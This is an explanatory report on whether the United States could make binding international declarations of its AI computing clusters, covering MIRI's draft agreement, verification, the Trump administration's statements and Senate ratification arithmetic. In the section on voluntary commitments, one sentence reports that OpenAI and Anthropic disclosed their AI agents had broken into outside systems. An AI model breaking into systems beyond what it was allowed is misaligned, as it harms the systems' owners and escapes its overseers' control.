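# US domestic politics and binding international declarations of AI computing clusters

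## What would the United States declare, and to whom?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which developers network into clusters, usually within one data center, so that thousands can work on a single task. A compute declaration is a government's formal report to another state or an international body on the AI clusters in its territory. Several proposed AI agreements would make these reports binding, meaning that governments would have a duty under international law to submit them, not just a political commitment. Verification is how the other parties check that a declaration is accurate and complete.

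As of December 2026, the United States has no binding international duty to declare its AI computing clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in detail what such a duty might look like. MIRI is a nonprofit whose staff think that superhuman AI, if built with present methods, would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft's fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead other countries in halting work toward such systems. Scher and colleagues call the text an end goal and concede, both there and in their 2026 conference version, that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is therefore evidence of what a declaration could contain, but not of what any government has offered.

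### Why count chips?

An agreement could track chips more easily than AI models, because chips pass through a few companies on their way to the buyer and each sale leaves a record. Anyone can copy a model file, and an outsider looking at a data center cannot tell which programs its computers are running. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language digest of the draft, describes the chip supply chain: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from ASML, a Dutch firm.

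Large clusters are also hard to hide. The H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, draws 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can photograph the transmission lines that feed it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An honest Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled H100s, but their estimate of how many have entered China is very wide, from 100,000 to 1 million.

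A chip count is only a rough measure of what a country could train. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. A cluster too small to matter today might matter in a few years, so any fixed reporting threshold would gradually become less useful. Their draft therefore lets officials lower the threshold and restricts some research as well as hardware.

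### What the draft would put on paper

The reporting duty applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The draft converts other chips into "H100-equivalents", each equal to 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner networks them to share work.

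Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, so the draft would reach far beyond hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers. Scher and colleagues note that the vast majority of AI chips sit in relatively few facilities, and they suggest an alternative that starts with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and works downward. A declaration with a much higher threshold would still cover most of the world's AI compute while exempting nearly every university and small firm, but it would miss the clusters that are hardest to find by other means.

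A government would have to report each covered cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects that link them. The first register would be due 120 days after the agreement took effect, with updates at least every 90 days after that. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the international body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

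The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates. In an appendix, governments are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by day ten, but the smallest covered clusters only by year two. Even if everyone acted in good faith, a first American register would probably cover the largest sites well but have gaps elsewhere.

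The draft has separate thresholds for training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. These count the total operations in a training run, whereas the cluster threshold measures capacity per second. A run above 10^22 operations requires an advance report and official approval. Runs above 10^24 are banned, as is further training of existing models above 10^23. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^24 in under three hours. The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, so it would have ruled out some training runs immediately.

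### Who would read it?

American declarations would go to a new organization, the Coalition Technical Body, which would sit under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, but also to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing so that each can run its own checks. The secrecy rules would therefore keep American declarations from third countries, the press and business competitors, but not from the Chinese government.

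MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, used the same threshold of 16 H100s but sent declarations to an International Superintelligence Agency. It appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 15-member council would oversee the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under *Article IV* of that draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

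Under the earlier design, the United States would have to trust an agency that keeps declarations secret, both to guard American data and to catch Chinese cheating. Under the later design, Washington could study the Chinese register itself, but Beijing could also study the American one. The later design is arguably better for a government that mainly wants to know what China has, though it is also easier for domestic opponents to attack.

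### Four duties in one text

People who argue about "declarations" often mean more than reporting clusters, because the MIRI draft and others like it combine that reporting with three other duties. The four duties are fairly easy to separate.

| Duty | What the MIRI draft requires | What the other side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring clusters | A register of every covered cluster, with an update at least every 90 days | Knowledge of where the chips are and how many there are |
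| Admitting inspectors | Continuous on-site checks at declared sites, plus up to 20 short-notice "challenge" inspections a year in each country | Evidence that the register is true, and of what the chips are doing |
| Limiting training | Approval for runs above 10^22 operations, a ban above 10^24 | A limit on the rival's AI progress |
| Sharing model details | Access to training code and data before a monitored run, and copies of the model on request | Insight into how the rival builds its systems |

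A country could accept the top row and refuse the other three. The draft's appendix on stages describes a similar arrangement. Before any limits exist, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware behind them and the locations and capacities of data centers. They would not disclose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithms. But they would disclose the "purpose and capabilities" of each system, which would reveal a little about the models. A negotiator who wanted a declaration of hardware alone would have to remove that requirement.

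*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by advisers to the United Nations, says that self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for outside checks, and the same logic applies to governments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that require a suspected country's consent from "national technical means", such as satellites, which require little or no access. Combined with the detection limits that Scher and colleagues give, this suggests that a declaration without inspections would be partly checkable for the biggest sites and close to an honor system for small ones.

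Inspection in the MIRI draft is also weaker than it looks, because a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council. The United States and China would each have a seat there, so either could block a visit to one of its own sites.

### A sample entry

The table below shows what one entry in an American register might look like. The company and site are invented, and the two right-hand columns are inferences about who would object to each field.

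| Field | Invented entry | Sensitive for a company? | Sensitive for a military? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prairie Lake Compute, Inc. | Rarely | Yes, if the operator is an agency or its contractor |
| Place | A named county in Nebraska, with coordinates | Slightly, since large sites are visible anyway | Yes, because coordinates help an attacker |
| Chip type and count | 40,000 Nvidia H100s | Yes, because rivals could infer spending and plans | Yes, because it shows the scale of a program |
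| Peak capacity | 39.6 quintillion operations per second (16-bit) | Yes, for the same reason as the count | Yes, for the same reason as the count |
| Serial numbers | 40,000 numbers in an annex | Yes, because they could expose suppliers and purchases | Yes, because they could expose a covert supply route |
| Interconnects | Type and speed of the links between chips | Yes, because network design is a trade secret | Yes, because it hints at what the site is for |

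Two of these fields, the operator and peak capacity, are not on the MIRI draft's list for the register. Leaving out capacity would conceal nothing, since anyone can calculate it by multiplying 40,000 chips by 990 trillion operations per second. Readers could also infer quite a lot about intentions from a few facts about hardware. They could work out that the chips alone draw 28 megawatts and that, on Scher and colleagues' efficiency assumptions, the site could reach the level at which the draft bans training in about seven hours.

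The owner of an ordinary commercial site would worry more about disclosing its chip count than its location, but for a secret government site, even being listed would reveal that it exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and they allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. But their draft has no national security exclusion for the register, meaning a clause that lets a government withhold sites or information on security grounds. The United States would therefore have to declare any Pentagon cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

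### Checking a claim without seeing everything

Much of the resistance to foreign inspection would soften if a country could prove a fact about its chips without exposing anything else. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026, examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete claims that someone can check. Its twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and others, which has some value in itself because each side tends to suspect the other's proposals. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses three approaches that it treats as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

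Earlier work suggests what oversight, proof and infrastructure could each involve. For oversight, the United Nations advisers point to audits by official bodies and protection for employees who report false statements. For proof, an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and share the result. The other party can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. For infrastructure, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust to run such private computations.

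Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Even with better cryptography, a proof about the chips in one building would not reveal a second building that nobody declared. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot rule out misuse of chips whose location they don't know. The register of clusters, a simple list of places and numbers, therefore has to come before the more sophisticated methods.

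### The American decisions in between

Official diplomacy in 2026 was narrower in scope. The May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi produced a dialogue on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks among the meeting's most important results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up again during Xi's visit to the White House in September. That month the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Such an alert would report a single event after it happens, so agreeing to send alerts would not commit either government to a register, which is a standing account of what a country owns.

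Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, argued in July 2026 that the most consequential decisions would fall within the two countries and not between them. For a binding compute declaration, the American share of those decisions forms a chain:

1. **Negotiation.** A president has to want a text and agree on its threshold, its recipients and its exceptions.
2. **Approval.** The Senate consents by two-thirds, or the president uses another legal form of agreement.
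3. **Domestic law.** Congress would probably have to pass a statute, because a promise between governments does not by itself give an agency clear power to demand serial numbers from a company.
4. **Data collection.** Some agency has to gather the facts from owners and check them, and the reporting threshold for large clusters in a 2023 executive order is no longer in force.
5. **Declaration.** The government decides what the final document contains and sends it.

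Different people control each step, and any of them could stop the process by refusing. The last step would also have to be repeated, because the MIRI draft would require an update at least every 90 days. Even an agreement that the Senate had approved would therefore depend on each later administration's willingness to keep filing.

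## What has the Trump administration said about international control of AI?

A compute declaration needs a president who wants to negotiate one, and Donald Trump has spent much of his second term arguing against international control of AI. His administration has talked a lot about "governance", "regulation" and "control", but its main statements do not mention a register of AI clusters, so its position on declarations can only be inferred. Officials have mostly objected to international organizations, whereas Trump has objected to opening American AI up to China. His objection is probably the more serious one for compute declarations.

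### One paragraph in the AI Action Plan

The administration's fullest official text on international control of AI is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan contains one paragraph and one recommendation on international governance bodies, under a heading about countering Chinese influence.

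The officials note that the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and other organizations have proposed frameworks for AI. They favor cooperation among "likeminded nations" to promote AI that reflects the values those countries have in common. But they write that "too many of these efforts" have advocated burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct" whose cultural agendas do not fit American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

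America's AI Action Plan recommends that the State and Commerce Departments use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This recommendation would make little sense if the administration had decided that no international governance of AI was acceptable, and the plan criticizes "too many" international governance efforts rather than all of them.

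Reporters have often read the paragraph more broadly than that. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* quotes it accurately but describes the plan as opposed to international bodies creating any AI governance frameworks. Yet the officials support international coordination in the plan's chapter on biosecurity. They want laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and they call it "essential" to work with allies so that other countries adopt the same tools and policies.

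The plan does not mention compute declarations, but its complaints about burden, cultural agendas and Chinese influence could be applied to MIRI's draft agreement. Critics could easily call the draft burdensome because it has a low threshold and requires frequent updates. That complaint would be harder to make against a register with a threshold of 100,000 chips. Few people would see a cultural agenda in a list of sites and serial numbers. Chinese influence would be the main difficulty, because China would help run the arrangement.

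The plan also repeats a line from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, in which he argued that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Vance was objecting to heavy rules, whoever writes them, so his argument applies fully to a ban on large training runs but only weakly to a register that limits nothing.

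### From "international bodies" to "global governance"

On September 24, 2025, two months after the plan came out, Kratsios put the American view to the UN Security Council in much harsher language. The sentence people remember begins "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", but the sources differ on the next word. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript made by speech-recognition software, and the UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, both continue "in global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has "and global governance of AI", which is how most people quote it. Neither UN text is an official record.

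If the word was "in", Kratsios was rejecting attempts by international bodies to take central control, whereas "and" would mean he was rejecting any attempt by them to govern AI. Both versions concern international bodies, and elsewhere in the speech he spoke well of other kinds of cooperation. He told the council that the way forward lay in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen and the independence and sovereignty of nations", and he finished by recommending "dealmaking and diplomacy".

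Another part of the speech is a bigger obstacle to compute declarations. Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. Fear of that risk is the main reason MIRI and others want declarations. An official who thinks the risk is imaginary has little reason to accept any burden to manage it, whoever receives the data.

Earlier in the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had told the council that agreements on AI would need verification technology, as nuclear agreements did, and had pointed delegates to the brief on verification by the UN's scientific advisers. Kratsios thanked him for his briefing but did not mention verification or compute reporting. Little can be inferred from an omission in a short speech, but his best-known statement contains no view on whether governments should count each other's chips.

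Observers took the speech as a rejection of nearly all international governance of AI. The Arms Control Association wrote that Kratsios "eschewed any sort of international oversight". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only the United States pushed back that week and detected US skepticism about voluntary compacts as well as UN rules. This slightly overstates US isolation at the Security Council meeting, where the Russian delegate also doubted that AI in general belonged on the council's agenda and complained that Western states had too many seats there.

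By February 2026, the administration had dropped its qualifier about international bodies. Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that the administration had said so many times, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reports that he also promoted American technology, urging countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building their own systems on it. Global rules would presumably make that technology harder to sell.

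Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, sounded milder in June 2026, nine months after Kratsios's speech. He told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet "adjudicated" where that conversation should lead. Governments can discuss all of these risks without counting anyone's chips, so his openness does not obviously extend to declarations of computing clusters.

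### Trump's own words in September 2026

At the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. He also announced that AI's official name would now be "Super Intelligence". The name covers all AI, not just the superhuman systems that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

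Xi Jinping came to Washington that same week. During the visit, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position with Xi's. The visit also produced an agreement. Late on Friday, September 25, a White House fact sheet announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

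The commitments lack detail. The fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is also unclear what either government would tell the other. Kratsios quickly set a limit on the talks, writing on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

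Leaving the White House the next day, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI. He compared warnings about the technology to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) then quotes him on China: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

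That last sentence is the closest thing on record to a presidential view of compute declarations. Trump was talking about cooperation with China in general, so applying it to a register of chips is an inference, but a small one, because a declaration is a way of opening up. Under MIRI's later design, China would receive the American list unfiltered.

Trump's reasoning is only partly sound. The leading country does have more to reveal, and its register would show its rival exactly how large the gap is. But it would also receive the rival's register, which would give it a better idea of whether the gap was closing. American officials have an obvious interest in knowing this, since so little is known about how many smuggled chips are in China. Trump treated openness only as a disadvantage. A defender of declarations would have to persuade him that the United States would get information in return,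 and that China would declare its clusters honestly.

KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story, reports that Trump said again on September 29 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones. The story paraphrases that reason. It quotes him more briefly as saying that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and "I want to keep it that way." He added that the United States already works with Xi's government "in so many ways". He had been rejecting cooperation for most of a week when The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared on October 2.

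The administration's position appeared unchanged in November. At talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### A promise instead of a duty

The administration has also preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules at home. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 asks but does not require developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On September 29, the leaders of six companies signed a White House Accord with Trump after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems.

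The accord is voluntary, although it describes itself as "morally binding", as Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a hostile commentary. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump set up to lead on the subject, also has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

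The accord has two drawbacks for compute declarations. It has no foreign party, so it commits the United States to nothing abroad. And if reports go no further than the companies' own boards, the government gains no new information to declare. A president who wanted to report American clusters to another country would need a different domestic system for collecting that information.

### Counting other countries' chips

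The administration is much more supportive of tracking compute when the chips are abroad. The AI Action Plan recommends that the Commerce Department and others explore "location verification features" on advanced AI chips, which would confirm where a chip is, to keep the chips out of "countries of concern". It also calls for Commerce to work with intelligence officials on enforcing export controls, and to expand checks on how foreign buyers use American chips wherever the risk of diversion is high. It separately calls for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

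Together these measures would give the US government much of the information that a foreign compute declaration would contain, but no other government would receive an American list in return. The same plan calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and foreign governments are meant to learn little about these centers.

Supporting export controls while opposing international declarations is consistent with wanting what Trump calls, on the plan's first page, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Export controls are conditions that a seller attaches to a sale, and a foreign buyer who dislikes them can, at least in theory, buy something else, whereas a declaration is a duty that a government accepts for its own territory.

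The administration wants to know where AI chips are in other countries, so it would struggle to argue that the location of chips is no business of any foreign government. It has also accepted that this takes cooperation. The plan calls for "plurilateral" controls, agreed among a limited group of countries, and for avoiding "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The word "sole" means that the plan does not exclude treaty bodies altogether, even for controls the administration badly wants. However, if allies sell rivals what the United States withholds, the plan recommends tariffs and an export rule that covers foreign-made products.

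### Three readings of the record

These statements could mean that the administration opposes any international limit on AI, that it opposes only supranational bodies, or that it has taken a bargaining position it might soften for the right offer. None of these readings fits the evidence perfectly.

| Evidence | Against any limit | Against supranational bodies only | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
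| The plan's support for work among likeminded nations and for allied chip controls | Poor fit | Good fit | Little bearing |
| Kratsios's 2025 speech | Good fit | Good fit, apart from the dismissal of existential risk | Little bearing |
| The US-China dialogue and incident channel | Fits, since neither limits anything | Good fit | Good fit |
| Trump on not opening up while leading | Good fit | Poor fit, since no supranational body was involved | Fits, since the reason could lapse |
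| Voluntary measures at home | Good fit | Little bearing | Poor fit, since there was no rival to bargain with |

The administration seems to oppose international limits on the United States, but not all international limits, since it wants more export controls. That position alone doesn't explain opposition to compute declarations, because a register without a cap restricts nobody's training. Opponents would also need to argue that disclosure itself does harm or that a register is the first step toward a cap. Trump has made the first argument, and Kratsios's warning about dialogue that drifts toward governance comes close to the second.

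The officials' statements, especially Helberg's, are consistent with an objection only to supranational bodies. So is the administration's conduct, since it has pulled out of several global organizations while continuing to make deals with individual governments, including an AI defense partnership with Britain that the British prime minister announced at the UN in September. If that were the only objection, a direct exchange of registers between Washington and Beijing should be acceptable. But Trump turned down a direct arrangement with Beijing on September 26, so changing who receives the declarations might satisfy his officials without changing his position.

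The possibility that Trump's refusal is a bargaining position is harder to rule out, partly because such a position would look like a refusal until it changed. His stated reason for not wanting to open up is that the United States leads, and that reason would weaken if the lead shrank or he came to doubt it. He also let his government set up a dialogue with China in the same week that he told reporters he didn't want to cooperate. On the other hand, negotiators normally let the other side know what would change their minds, and neither Trump nor his officials have publicly done so. The preference for voluntary measures at home also suggests a real dislike of binding rules, since tactics toward China cannot explain why the accord does not require American companies to report to their own government.

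The best-supported reading is therefore that the administration opposes binding duties on the United States but accepts or promotes them for others, and that under Trump it also objects to openness for as long as America is ahead. Its position may also be partly a bargaining tactic, though this is unproven. Evidence of bargaining would most likely emerge in the Super Intelligence Dialogue. If the United States asked there for data on Chinese clusters, China would likely ask for the same in return, and the administration would have to decide what it would accept in exchange for its own list.

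## Could a compute treaty win two-thirds of the Senate?

If the dialogue with Beijing did produce an exchange of registers and a president wanted to make it binding, the most demanding way to do so would be an Article II treaty, which the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. In the Senate that sits from January 2027, with all 100 senators voting, a compute treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. The Senate has never voted on a declaration of AI clusters, so any forecast has to rest on how senators treated other agreements and on what they have said about AI and China.

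### From signature to ratification

The president or an envoy first signs the treaty. A signature shows that the government intends to join, but it does not put the treaty's duties into effect. The president then sends the text to the Senate, a step called transmittal. There is no deadline for this, and some presidents never do it. Bill Clinton's administration, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

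*Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the next steps. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate with or without a recommendation, or not act. Senate rules keep a treaty secret until senators agree to release it, which they typically do as soon as the committee receives it. A compute treaty's threshold, recipients and exceptions would therefore be public almost from the start. The register could stay confidential because governments would file it later and separately.

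A treaty that the committee ignores stays with it until the Senate disposes of the treaty or sends it back, whereas a bill expires when the two-year Congress ends. This gives sponsors more time, but a compute treaty would become outdated while it waited. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer would need only about one-eightieth as much computation for the same result after four years, so by 2031 a threshold written in 2027 would miss many of the clusters its drafters wanted to cover.

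If the committee reports the treaty, the majority leader can bring it to the floor with a motion that can't be debated. Opponents can still debate the treaty itself at length, and ending that debate against their will takes 60 votes. Senators may amend the treaty's text before they turn to the "resolution of ratification", which is what they vote on. They can attach reservations, understandings and other conditions to that resolution.

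The Senate can attach conditions to a treaty by a simple majority, while the final vote needs two-thirds. In the new Senate, 44 Republicans and seven Democrats could therefore attach a reservation exempting every military cluster from the register, even if most of the treaty's supporters opposed it. The supporters would then choose between a weaker treaty and none. China could reject the reservation or claim the same exemption for its own military, and Washington would lose the part of the Chinese register it probably wants most. An amendment to the text would be worse for the sponsors because it would send American negotiators back to Beijing.

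The Senate's consent allows the president to ratify a treaty, but the president can still decline, for instance because the senators' conditions have undermined the agreement. The treaty binds the United States only after the president ratifies it and its own terms for taking effect are met.

### Two-thirds of whom?

The Constitution requires that "two-thirds of the Senators present concur" in a treaty. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service, this means two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as the Senate has a quorum. The number of votes needed therefore depends on how many senators vote.

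| Senators voting | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 34 |
| 99 | 66 | 34 |
| 97 | 65 | 33 |

A treaty needs at least two yes votes for every no vote. A doubtful senator who misses the vote therefore helps the sponsors somewhat, and persuading an opponent to stay away can be easier than persuading one to switch sides.

### Three votes and one that never came

Four treaties from the past three decades give some idea of what senators will accept.

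| Treaty | Result | Yes votes needed | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1999) | 48 to 51 | 66 | 4 |
| New START (2010) | 71 to 26 | 65 | 13 |
| Disabilities convention (2012) | 61 to 38 | 66 | 8 |
| Law of the Sea convention | No floor vote | n/a | n/a |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear test explosions. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for about two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, Republican leaders scheduled one at short notice, and the treaty failed to win even a majority. Opponents mainly argued that monitors could miss small or well-hidden tests, and that the United States could not be sure its own warheads would keep working without testing.

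The argument about hidden tests applies readily to compute. A treaty that covered clusters of 16 chips would require senators to trust China about thousands of sites that are hard to find from outside. A treaty that covered only sites above 100,000 chips would be much easier to defend. The argument about warheads applies less well, because the test ban would have stopped the United States from testing them, whereas a register without limits on training would not stop it from doing anything.

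New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is an example of a successful bargain. To win Republican votes, the Obama administration promised roughly $85 billion over ten years to modernize the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Senators also attached language meant to protect missile defense. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had bargained hardest for the money, still voted no, but 13 other Republicans voted yes. The spending pledge probably did more than any other concession to win their votes.

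The disabilities convention would have required much less of the United States. It drew heavily on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had been law since 1990, and its supporters said American law would not need to change. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by war wounds, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The convention still fell five votes short. The most damaging objection concerned sovereignty. Opponents warned that a United Nations committee would second-guess American parents, especially those who homeschool, although the committee can only make recommendations. Many Republicans also objected to approving any treaty in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, although the Senate had approved New START in one.

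This is a bad precedent for the MIRI draft, whose Coalition Technical Body would send inspectors and approve the movement of chips. That is far more power than the disabilities committee has, since the committee can only give advice. If even that committee lost the disabilities convention the votes it needed, sponsors of a compute treaty have good reason to prefer a direct exchange between two governments.

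The Law of the Sea convention sets rules for navigation, fishing and mining in the oceans. Ronald Reagan refused to sign it because of its rules on mining the deep seabed. Negotiators revised those rules, and Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it unanimously in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but no majority leader brought it to the floor. By July 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to block it in a full Senate. They objected mainly to giving an international authority power over seabed mining and a share of the revenue.

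The Navy and much of the oil industry supported the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the full Senate never voted on it. Support from the Pentagon and the hyperscalers would therefore not guarantee that a compute treaty passes. However, the Senate has accepted an international body and intrusive reporting before, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

### Counting the Senate of January 2027

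Before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Democrats then took nine Republican seats, in Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, Iowa, Texas, Kansas, South Carolina, Mississippi and Alaska. The last result, on November 17, brought the caucus to 56 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who are not Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

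Republicans will have the other 44 seats. If all 100 senators vote and the whole Democratic caucus supports a treaty, it needs 67 − 56 = 11 Republican votes. It would have needed 20 in the outgoing Senate. In the new Senate, the number falls to 10 if one Republican is absent and to 9 if three are, but rises to 12 if three Democrats are absent instead.

A treaty in 2027 would need eleven Republican votes, which is not an absurd number. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, when the Democratic caucus had 58 members. But nearly all of those thirteen have left the Senate, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska appears to be the only one who will still be there in 2027.

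Assuming that every Democrat would support the treaty is optimistic. The caucus will include new members from Texas, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi, who must win reelection in states where a deal with China could be easy to attack. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one.

Two Democrats will have a lot of influence over whether a treaty gets a vote. Chris Coons of Delaware is set to chair the Foreign Relations Committee because Jeanne Shaheen, a leading advocate of New START, did not run again, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Chuck Schumer of New York will control the floor as majority leader. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported on December 1 that he had beaten Chris Van Hollen of Maryland in a vote of Senate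 Democrats. The House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats, does not vote on treaties, but it would vote on implementing legislation, the statute that gives an international obligation force inside the United States.

Neither Coons nor Schumer can start the process. Trump is president until January 2029, so any treaty that reaches the new Senate before then will be one he chose to send. If he asked for a compute treaty, many Republicans would probably follow him, and with the Democrats united it would need only 11 of the 44 Republicans. The Senate approved Reagan's 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 while Democrats controlled the chamber. For the next two years, the main obstacle is therefore Trump's own view that a country in the lead should not open up. The Senate vote would be the harder obstacle only for a later, Democratic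 president.

### Seventeen signatures

The best evidence of support in the Senate is a letter that Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats sent to Trump on September 23, 2026, the day before Xi's visit to the White House. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how developers build, test and use the most advanced AI models. The senators wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

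The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, in which two hostile governments had still agreed on ways to check each other's compliance.

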